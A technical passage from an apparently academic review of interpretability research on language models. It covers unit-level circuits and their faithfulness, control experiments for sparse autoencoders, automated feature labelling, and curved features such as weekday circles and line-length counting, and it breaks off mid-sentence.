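These experiments contradict the assumption that individual units are too distributed to be useful for tracing circuits, but they do not show that each unit has one meaning. The clearest counterexamples come from the same researchers' study of addition. Across 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, some units' contributions depended almost entirely on the last digit of the answer. The best unit for sums ending in 1 distinguished them from other sums nearly perfectly, but its automatically generated description was about the word "and" before lists and did not suggest any role in arithmetic.

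Positive and negative activations of the same unit can also have different meanings. In the agreement circuit, one unit activated positively for the English word "it" and negatively for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore treated each unit as two features, one for each sign. They scored how easily the texts that activate one feature could be told apart from texts that activate others. At the strongest activations, units did about as well as the features of transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP. When the test also included weaker activations, the units' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoders' did. A label based on a unit's strongest examples may therefore be wrong for much of its other activity. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes an automated system that instead gives a unit several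 labels, for example one for causes and another for prepositions.

Some specific items have no unit of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for the unit and the transcoder feature that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The example that activated the feature most strongly contained the phrase about 76% of the time, while the example that activated the unit most strongly almost never did. A weighted sum of units might still represent these phrases, but labeling units one by one would miss them.

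A circuit for one example may explain only part of how a network performs a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models. Each circuit contained the 10% of MLP units with the highest scores for that example. On average, units that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up only about 4% of each circuit. Ablating these shared units still reduced accuracy much more than ablating random ones, and harmed their own task far more than other tasks. A small set of units thus seems to matter across a task, although most of each circuit varies between examples.

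The scoring method also strongly affects which units a circuit includes. For the same task, circuits from RelP and from a method based on integrated gradients shared only 16% of their combined units. At least one of the circuits must leave out units that matter or include units that don't, unless the model has many interchangeable routes to the same answer.

Subject-verb agreement may also be an unusually easy case. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that a model needed about 1% of its MLP units, some 4,600, to reach 80% accuracy on addition when the researchers fixed all the others at their averages. Ablating certain units increased the correct answer's average lead but made the model wrong more often. A circuit can therefore score well on a measure based on that lead, like the one in the agreement experiment, without reproducing the model's answers. Such failures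 are hard to notice in templates with two possible verbs, and these templates poorly represent the open-ended text that people want to oversee.

### Small circuits through cancellation

Suppose three units determine the lead of the correct verb. Relative to their average activations, unit A adds 5, unit B adds 4 and unit C subtracts 5, which gives a lead of 4. Ablating A and C leaves the lead at 4, so a circuit containing only B has a perfect faithfulness of 1. Ablating only B reduces the lead to 0, so the circuit's completeness is also perfect. Yet A and C each have a larger effect than B, and are missing from the circuit only because their effects cancel out.

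With millions of units to choose from, a search can exploit such cancellations. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 LessWrong post, Drori searched for circuits in models trained with few connections. The search found about 30 components that performed a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, with more than 95% accuracy. A commenter who works on a related method suspected that cancellation also affects recent results on individual units, but had not checked.

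Arora and colleagues rank units by their separate contributions instead of searching for a combination that works. This leaves less room for cancellation, and Drori expects such methods to be more faithful for the same reason, though the post does not test them. A near-perfect score still shows only that the millions of ablated units have little effect in total, and some of them may push strongly in opposite directions. These opposing effects don't always balance. Some circuits in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) have a faithfulness above 1 because the units outside them suppress the correct answer overall.

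The common check of ablating a random group of the same size doesn't establish what the selected units represent. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 units in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the lead of the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. But replacing the selected units' activations with those from questions about other capitals made no difference, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on this constant signal, but there was no evidence that the units carried information about any particular city. Fixing units at their averages, as Arora and colleagues did in their main tests, avoids this mistake.

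The interpretability company Goodfire showed that removing 18 units changed a model's answer to a *Lion King* riddle from Scar, the villain, to Simba, the main character. This prompted Yavuz to test two-step questions too. In three small models, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected units from the first step ("Who is the main character?") into the full question. The models then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Copying random units never had this effect. In 17 of those 28 cases, either of two groups with no units in common could change the preference on its own. So a group of units can be enough to change an answer without being the only place where the model represents it.

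The intermediate answer was also the small models' most typical mistake without intervention. Intervening on the "say a capital" unit in Llama likewise changed the answer from "Austin" to the intermediate answer, "Texas". This change may therefore have been easier to cause than a change to an unrelated answer, although it still fits the unit's label.

A stricter test would let an adversary choose which of the supposedly unnecessary parts to remove. In the example with three units, the adversary would remove A and leave C, which turns the lead of 4 into a deficit of 1 and shows that the circuit is incomplete. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds this test into the training of its decomposition. Applied to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the method found parts that are interpretable and more robust than the alternatives.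 Those parts are pieces of the model's weight matrices and need not correspond to individual units. The experiments on Llama removed everything outside the circuit at once, so they don't show whether its circuits of about 200 units would pass the stricter test.

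## Sparse dictionaries compared with control conditions

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to find features that no single unit represents, and to get a short list of items that people could name. But a dictionary produces such a list whether or not its items are features of the model. Researchers have therefore run the usual tests on deliberately randomised dictionaries and models, to see whether the tests can distinguish features of the model from other items.

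### From one layer to commercial models

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a language model with a single layer of 512 MLP units. They first tried to make the units readable by training models with very sparse activations, but units could still be polysemantic. They then trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from an ordinary model.

One of the researchers rated the interpretability of individual units and of latents from a dictionary of 4,096, without knowing which was which. The median unit scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. No single unit responded specifically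 to Arabic script, and the unit with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied them to GPT-4. The method evidently worked on commercial models, but the dictionaries could now have millions of latents, far too many for people to label by hand.

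### How a latent gets its label and score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, automated the job in three steps.

1. They run the model on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent is active.
2. They show a second language model 40 short passages that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a brief description of the pattern.
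3. They give a scoring model this label and a set of new passages, half of which activate the latent. In a test called detection, the scoring model decides which passages activate the latent. In a test called fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places.

For example, if the label describes words for returning or reversing, the scoring model should accept "were forced to retreat" and reject "frozen pizzas, snacks". The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5. For a dictionary trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, the median latent scored 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned to latents at random.

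Both tests treat a latent as either on or off, so a good score gives little information about how strongly the latent activates. An older method by Bills and colleagues had the scoring model predict the activation at every token, but Paulo and colleagues argue that most of a sparse latent's variation lies in whether it is active at all. One latent for web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on the older test, because the scoring model could recognise a marked web address but could not predict which parts of it activated the latent.

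The label can depend on which examples the labelling model is given. When given the passages that activated one latent most strongly, the model labelled the latent as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. This label scored 0.80 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. When the passages came from the whole range of activations, the new label also included "buffs" (enthusiasts) and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.95 and 0.93. The latent apparently responded in part to the letters "buff", which was not clear from its strongest examples.

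For another latent, the strongest examples produced the better label, which was about food and leftovers and scored 0.89 on both tests. Examples from the whole range produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 and 0.54. On average, though, examples from the whole range gave better labels. Testing labels only on strong activations would hide this difference, because narrow labels work best there. Even for the Arabic latent, 98% of active tokens were Arabic at high activations, but only 25% were when the latent was barely active.

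A label's score also depends on the passages that don't activate the latent, which researchers usually choose at random. Suppose a latent responds to "bank" only in the financial sense, but its label is "the word 'bank'". Random passages rarely contain the word, so the label would score almost perfectly even though it wrongly predicts that the latent responds to river banks. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest taking counterexamples from passages that activate similar latents.

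A low score is also ambiguous. The food latent scored anywhere from 0.54 to 0.89 depending only on its label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues more generally that such scores mix the quality of the labelling with the readability of the latent. Some latents are also easier to describe by what they do than by what activates them. One in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words associated with reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple description, and it scored only 0.6 for detection.

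### Randomising the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, each with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, and checked whether each true feature had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction.

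A dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well from items that don't match the underlying features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four dictionary designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while a variant called BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

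This artificial task may be harder than the real one. For 20 active features out of 3,200, the compressed-sensing expression $K \log(N/K)$ is just over 100, and the task had only 100 dimensions. For the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model, with 160 of 73,728 latents active, the expression is about 980, and the model has 2,304 dimensions. If the real features are about as numerous and sparse as the latents, they should be easier to recover than the artificial ones.

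Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers compared ordinary dictionaries with three handicapped ones, trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent has a random direction that never changes. Training adjusts only what activates the latent.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each latent are random and never change. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the latents' directions.
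- In the soft-frozen decoder, each latent's direction starts out random and can turn by at most about 37 degrees. Training adjusts the encoder freely.

They scored labels much as Paulo and colleagues had. They also used sparse probing, which finds the latent that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews and measures how accurately that latent alone classifies new reviews. In a causal editing test, they replaced some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then give Japan as the country Paris is in but still give French as the language spoken there. The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries.

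| Dictionary | Variance explained | Label score | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | above 0.7 for about 30% of latents | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues compare sparse autoencoders with the best baseline for each test. The baseline scores 0.87 against the autoencoders' 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. They conclude that good scores on these tests don't establish that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders as such.

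However, the baselines are only partly random. A direction that must stay within 37 degrees of its starting point $r$ can become $0.8r + 0.6f$, where $f$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Its cosine similarity with $f$ is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal about real features. Limiting the turn to 18 degrees reduces the maximum similarity to about 0.3. This lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so the freedom to turn explains only part of the baseline's success. An untrained dictionary does fail the label tests, for which Paulo and colleagues measured scores of 0.55 (fuzzing) and 0.54 (detection).

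The editing scores also need a different baseline, because an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 for leaving everything except the target intact. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained dictionary. The frozen decoder's 0.55 in the table is therefore close to the score for doing nothing, although the soft-frozen decoder does match the trained dictionary.

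The controls did not match the trained dictionary on every result. In 30 comparisons across layers, models and designs, the trained dictionary explained significantly more variance every time, and it was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Some of the remaining ties may reflect imprecise tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) estimates that two probing scores from single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be trustworthy. Two other tests in the same standard suite, at some settings, gave dictionaries worse scores the longer they trained. The label score was fairly repeatable, but Chanin could not check it against known features because artificial activations have no text to label.

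The same uncertainty affects Korznikov and colleagues' suggestion that TopK's success with artificial features doesn't carry over to language models. Their evidence is that frozen versions of TopK also do well there, but if the tests can't detect whether a dictionary has the right features, they can't show that TopK lacks them.

### Randomising the model

A dictionary might also score well when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained ordinary dictionaries on the randomized models. The label scores were often close to those for the trained models, especially for the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters. In a separate control, the researchers kept the trained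 weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that no token had a consistent representation, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

The text probably accounts for much of this. Any given word is rare, and even a random network produces related activations whenever it occurs. A latent for the word "return" could therefore have an accurate label that reflects only the input rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random networks they still responded to only one or a few. Bricken and colleagues had similarly found that many latents responded to single tokens when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. They could make little sense of the rest.

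The result from Heap and colleagues concerns the average label score, in which a latent for one word counts as much as a latent for an abstract idea if both labels predict well. They do not claim that dictionaries learn nothing extra from trained models.

### Different runs, different latents

Even a latent with an accurate label may exist in only one dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same activations and changed only the random starting weights. In dictionaries with 131,000 latents for one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between runs. TopK dictionaries were less consistent than those trained with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, even at the same sparsity. If a researcher finds no latent for a topic, the model may still represent it, and another run might have found one. Paulo and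 Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

The shared latents may matter more than you would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable latents mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text and had little effect individually. Together, however, they reflected structure that recurs across runs, which each dictionary splits into latents differently.

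The size of the dictionary changes the latents too. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, one latent covered all base64 strings, which encode computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents there were three, mainly for letters, for digits and for strings that encode readable text, and with 16,384 there were many more. This is called feature splitting. The separate latent for digits helped to predict the next token, because the model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit on its own is unlikely to be followed by another digit. All these descriptions can be accurate, but they don't establish how many base64 features the model has.

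A related problem is absorption, in which a latent for something general fails to activate in some cases and more specific latents activate instead. Suppose a model represents "Arabic script" and "the prefix *al-*" (Arabic for "the") by two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. Every *al-* is also Arabic script, so a dictionary with one latent for each feature would activate both, for a total activation of 2. But a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. This is sparser and just as accurate, so training favours it. The "Arabic script" latent then stays off whenever *al-* appears.

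The real Arabic latent behaved this way. In a random sample of text, it failed to respond to five instances of *al-*, while another latent specific to Arabic script responded to all five. The label "Arabic script" is wrong in these cases, but the usual test would rarely detect the error, because Arabic is so uncommon in the text that randomly chosen passages would almost never include an *al-* that the latent missed.

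### Scores based on human annotations

If the tests are at fault, better tests should separate good dictionaries from bad ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests for image models, using photographs that people had already labelled with their contents. One collection lists 312 attributes of birds, such as the colour or pattern of each body part.

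The first test checks whether each attribute has a set of up to three latents such that at least one is active when the attribute is present and none is active otherwise. Allowing several latents accounts for feature splitting. The test counts each latent as on or off, regardless of activation strength. Larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained dictionary when they compare sizes.

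The second test uses pairs of images that differ in only one respect, so each image without an attribute closely resembles one that has it. An image-editing model makes the change, for instance by replacing a bird's plain breast with a spotted one or removing an umbrella from a scene. Latents matched to an added attribute should switch on, and those matched to a removed one should switch off.

Both scores dropped sharply for an untrained dictionary and for random activations, and the second score fell almost to zero. Existing measures separated the conditions less reliably, and one rated the untrained dictionary above the trained ones. The two new tests didn't always agree. As TopK dictionaries for the bird photographs grew, they matched the annotations better but responded to the edits much less reliably, so some of the additional matches were probably coincidences in the photographs. The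 researchers recommend moderately sized dictionaries.

This shows that the scores are part of the problem, but it doesn't settle the hardest comparison, which is with the partly trained baselines of Korznikov and colleagues. An untrained dictionary is much easier to beat, and even the ordinary label test can detect one. Annotations also cover only what people thought to record, so a latent for something unfamiliar is not counted. On the bird photographs, all the dictionaries scored well below linear readouts trained directly on the attributes, which suggests that the dictionaries missed information the activations contained.

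*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) evaluates dictionaries without annotations by comparing their latents on pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject. Gulko, Peng and Kumar report a correlation of about 0.7 between its rankings of dictionaries and those of an existing label-based benchmark. They treat this as evidence that CE-Bench works, but the two benchmarks could agree and still share a fault.

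### What a high readability score certifies

A high label score means that someone who knows the label can predict when the latent will be active on passages like those in the test, so the test needs to include weak activations and near misses. A researcher also needs a baseline to tell how much of the score is due to training. A label score of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the soft-frozen decoder, shows only that letting the directions move freely added 0.03.

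The score doesn't show that the model uses the latent. A sparse autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on what the rest of the model does with them, so effects on the output provide separate evidence. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, as the label implied. This test is more specific than the causal editing test, where training selects which of many thousands of latents to exchange, so the edit may succeed through a combination that no label would have predicted.

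Rating the latents also cannot show how much of the model the dictionary covers, because only latents in the dictionary are rated. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the reconstruction from their 4,096 latents, the model lost 21% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP normally provides, and even perfect labels for every latent would not have explained that loss.

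## Features that vary continuously

Most of the latents described so far stand for something that a text either contains or doesn't, such as Arabic script. Dates, positions and counts have ordered values, some closer together than others. A network could give each value a separate direction, or it could arrange the values along a curve in activation space, much as the head-direction system arranges headings around a ring. Researchers call such a curve, or a surface that works the same way, a manifold. Each item in a sparse dictionary is a single direction, so a dictionary needs several to represent a curve.

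### Weekdays and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched language models for features that need more than one dimension. They excluded features that split into independent parts, such as a location's latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. To find candidates, they grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in one group's reconstructions, as did the months and the years of the twentieth century in others.

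Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 143 of 144 similar questions about months. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 and 10 of the 144 correctly, even though it represents weekdays and months in circles. Finding a circle therefore doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

An intervention tested whether the more capable models use theirs. The researchers numbered the days α = 0 to 6 and trained a linear readout to place each day at the point

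$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right).$$

They replaced the point for Monday, for example, with the point for Friday, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the model towards the answer for Friday almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, so two coordinates contained nearly all the information the model needed about the starting day.

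This doesn't show how the model gets from the starting day to the answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition for such questions. Asked which month is six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Copying part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from questions about months into unrelated sums made it give the expected total, or that total plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Much of the addition depends on 28 MLP units in one layer, which respond periodically to the total, for example to every fifth or tenth number. The circle of months is present where the model reads the month's name, but the model doesn't reach the answer by rotating around it.

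It is also doubtful that the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the representation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

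Sentences that left the day uncertain mostly moved the activation inwards from one of the two candidate days, rather than filling the gaps between days. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early activation steadily around the circle, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. A list of seven names in cyclic order therefore describes this feature well. But weekdays are themselves discrete, and the researchers leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

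### How a model keeps track of line length

Character counts have many more values and are a better example of a scale. Some documents start a new line whenever the next word would exceed a fixed width. To predict such text, a language model must track the length of the current line, although its input tokens aren't marked with their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. In the paper's main example, the width is 50 and the current line has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, counting the space before it and the period after it, so the model should start a new line.

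The model works in four steps and relies mainly on attention heads, the parts of an attention block that compare the current token with earlier ones and copy information from those that match.

1. It counts the characters in the current line. Heads in the first two layers estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and adjust it if the tokens are unusually long or short.
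2. It measures the line width. At each line break, it records the number of characters since the previous break.
3. It compares the count with the width. Certain heads rotate the curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A head then attends strongly to the line break when the current line is almost full. Several heads with different offsets together indicate how many characters remain.
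4. It compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. These two quantities vary in directions nearly at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. A straight line would make the third step difficult, although the model might seem to store the count along one because a linear readout predicted it very accurately.

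A simplified version, with a circle in place of the curve, shows why. A count $c$ sits at an angle of $2c$ degrees and a width $w$ at $2w$ degrees. A head adds 10 degrees to the count's angle and measures the match by the cosine of the difference between the two angles. The match is perfect whenever five characters remain, as with 45 of 50 or 75 of 80. With 20 characters remaining, it falls to cos 30° ≈ 0.87 for any width. If the model instead stored the count and width as single numbers and multiplied them, 45 × 50 would give 2,250, while 60 × 80 would give 4,800 even though 20 characters remain. No threshold on the product would work for both widths, because one low enough to detect the first case would also be passed by the second. The additional dimensions of the real curve make nearby counts easier to distinguish.

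Interventions support this account. Removing the six dimensions greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within those dimensions changed whether the model started a new line. Some of the relevant heads also respond to "@@", a marker used in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the example diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of the line break, while most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only moderate effects.

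T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models. The curve was less clear in GPT-2 models, which predicted only 12–20% of line breaks, depending on their size. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a character-count subspace at layer 5 increased the error in placing line breaks from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a line width of 150, but had little effect at smaller widths.

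### How a dictionary divides a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku as a family of ten latents in a sparse dictionary. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. Two or three were active at a time, and their relative strengths specified the count more precisely than any single latent's range did. This is called tiling, because the latents cover the curve piece by piece.

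Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show why training can favour many latents that each cover a small part of a continuous feature. They trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct points on a circle of radius 1, with a penalty on the sum of the activations. With 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent covered an arc of the circle, and the loss fell as the arcs became shorter.

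The reason is easiest to see at a point halfway between two neighbouring latents whose directions are an angle $\delta$ apart. To reconstruct this point exactly, the two activations must add up to

$$\frac{1}{\cos(\delta/2)}.$$

With four evenly spaced latents, $\delta$ is 90 degrees and the sum is 1.41. The sum falls to 1.08 with eight latents and 1.01 with 24. Adding latents therefore reduces the penalty, even though the first four could already reconstruct every point on the circle.

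A dictionary has a limited number of latents, so those that divide a common curve more finely aren't available for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues model this by writing the total loss as $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$, where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it when it has $n_i$ latents. They assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, common features keep absorbing latents, and the number of features found by a dictionary of size $N$ grows only as

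$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, both within the range of their rough estimates, a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features. In a simulation with one curved feature and many on-off features, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real models. When they let the distance from the centre vary too, as it would if a feature had different strengths, adding latents stopped helping after about two per dimension, so a circle in two dimensions would take only about four. Points on the weekday circles that Engels and colleagues found do vary in their distance from the centre. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, larger dictionaries divided the character counts into ranges very similar to those of smaller dictionaries, rather than into finer ones.

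In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined real dictionaries more systematically. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then generated sentences that varied one continuous quantity, such as temperature, age or colour, and measured how well small sets of latents could reconstruct the resulting curve.

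Ideally, a dictionary would need only about three latents to represent a curve in a three-dimensional space, and they would be active together along the whole curve. The real dictionaries needed many more, which covered overlapping parts of the curves. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. To represent calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade.

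They also tested dictionaries on artificial data containing 48 known manifolds. The dictionaries represented the manifolds most compactly when about four latents could be active at once. Allowing fewer broke the manifolds into pieces, and allowing more added redundant latents. The number of pieces a curve appears to have therefore depends partly on how many active latents the researcher allows.

### Do curves explain the failures of dictionaries?

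In their introduction, Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved features explain three known problems: dictionaries differ between training runs, steering a model with a single latent is unreliable, and labels for individual latents can mislead. They don't test these explanations directly, but other results are relevant to each.

If a feature is a perfect circle, rotating all its latents by a few degrees gives a different dictionary that works equally well. Separate runs could then find different latents that together cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents jointly reflect structure that recurs across runs, which fits this prediction. But most of those latents responded to rare surface patterns in text, which don't obviously belong to a continuous scale. Curves also don't always make a dictionary unstable. The character-count latents were consistent across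 dictionary sizes, perhaps because the start of the line gives the curve a fixed end. A more direct test would compare how often latents on known curves reappear between runs with how often other latents do.

The explanation of unreliable steering has more support. A straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve. On an ideal weekday circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 22% of the radius from the centre, so it represents no day clearly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared steering along a fitted curve with steering in a straight line in Llama 3.1 8B. Following the curve shifted the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next, while following the straight line made them jump between days that aren't neighbours. Across weekdays, months, letters and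 ages, steering along the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to those the model produces without intervention.

However, Wurgaft and colleagues compared moving along the curve with moving in a straight line between two average activations, not with changing a single latent. They also intervened in a late layer. Gupta and colleagues found that moving along a curve in an early layer produces abrupt changes, so following a curve doesn't guarantee a smooth effect.

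Curves also explain some misleading labels. T-Tech found latents that were active over particular ranges of positions in a line, but their automatic labels, although plausible, often didn't describe this role. Gurnee and colleagues similarly saw dozens of latents that were vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after testing them on specially wrapped text. Someone who saw only the latent for 35 to 55 characters would have little reason to suspect that it was part of a count.

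Several other failures occur without curves. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries that could miss most of the artificial features, even though these were all straight directions. Absorption can occur with just two straight directions. Curves also do not explain the incomplete label for the "buff" latent or the high label scores for randomised networks.

The scope of the explanation depends on how common curved features are, which none of these studies measured. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2 by how clearly each group needed more than one dimension, and the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th. The researchers found few other interpretable examples and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

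### When a scale is the better explanation

The character count is graded and distributed, but it can be explained briefly and precisely as a curve with a scale from 1 to 150. Dividing it into the ten discrete latents makes it harder to understand. A name like "35 to 55 characters" suggests boundaries that the model doesn't have, and explaining how the model compares the count with the line width requires a table of interactions between many latents, instead of just a rotation of the curve. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra difficulty a "complexity tax".

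A list of names represents weekdays more faithfully than a scale does, because the model doesn't seem to use the points between the days. To choose between a scale and a list, a researcher has to test what happens at intermediate points, as Gupta and colleagues did. The shape of the curve isn't enough evidence, since fitting software will draw a smooth line through seven points whether or not the model uses the points between them.

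Finding the curve is harder. Wurgaft and colleagues could fit theirs because they knew the correct answer to every question and could average the activations for each one. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with only readouts and interventions, and made little progress. They hadn't thought to distinguish the current count from the line width, they didn't expect the model to store the width only at line breaks, and they were looking for a straight line. They could draw the curves only after the sparse dictionary showed them which quantities to look for.

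Bhalla and colleagues tried to find curves without first choosing which quantity to look for. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate known curves for colours, days and temperatures. So Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other, allowing for how often each is active. Latents that tile the same curve often exclude one another, because a temperature can't be both high and low. This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one they hadn't known about, for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They still call this grouping "a workaround, not a solution", because latents that respond to several things blur the boundaries between groups.

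## Experiments that force activations to be discrete

Researchers have also tried to remove graded activity instead of decomposing it afterwards. Some change the model so that its activations become sparser or discrete. Others leave the model unchanged and restrict a dictionary's latents to on or off. The mildest of these changes only discourages features from spreading over many units.

### Softmax linear units

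Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the nonlinear function in a language model's MLPs with

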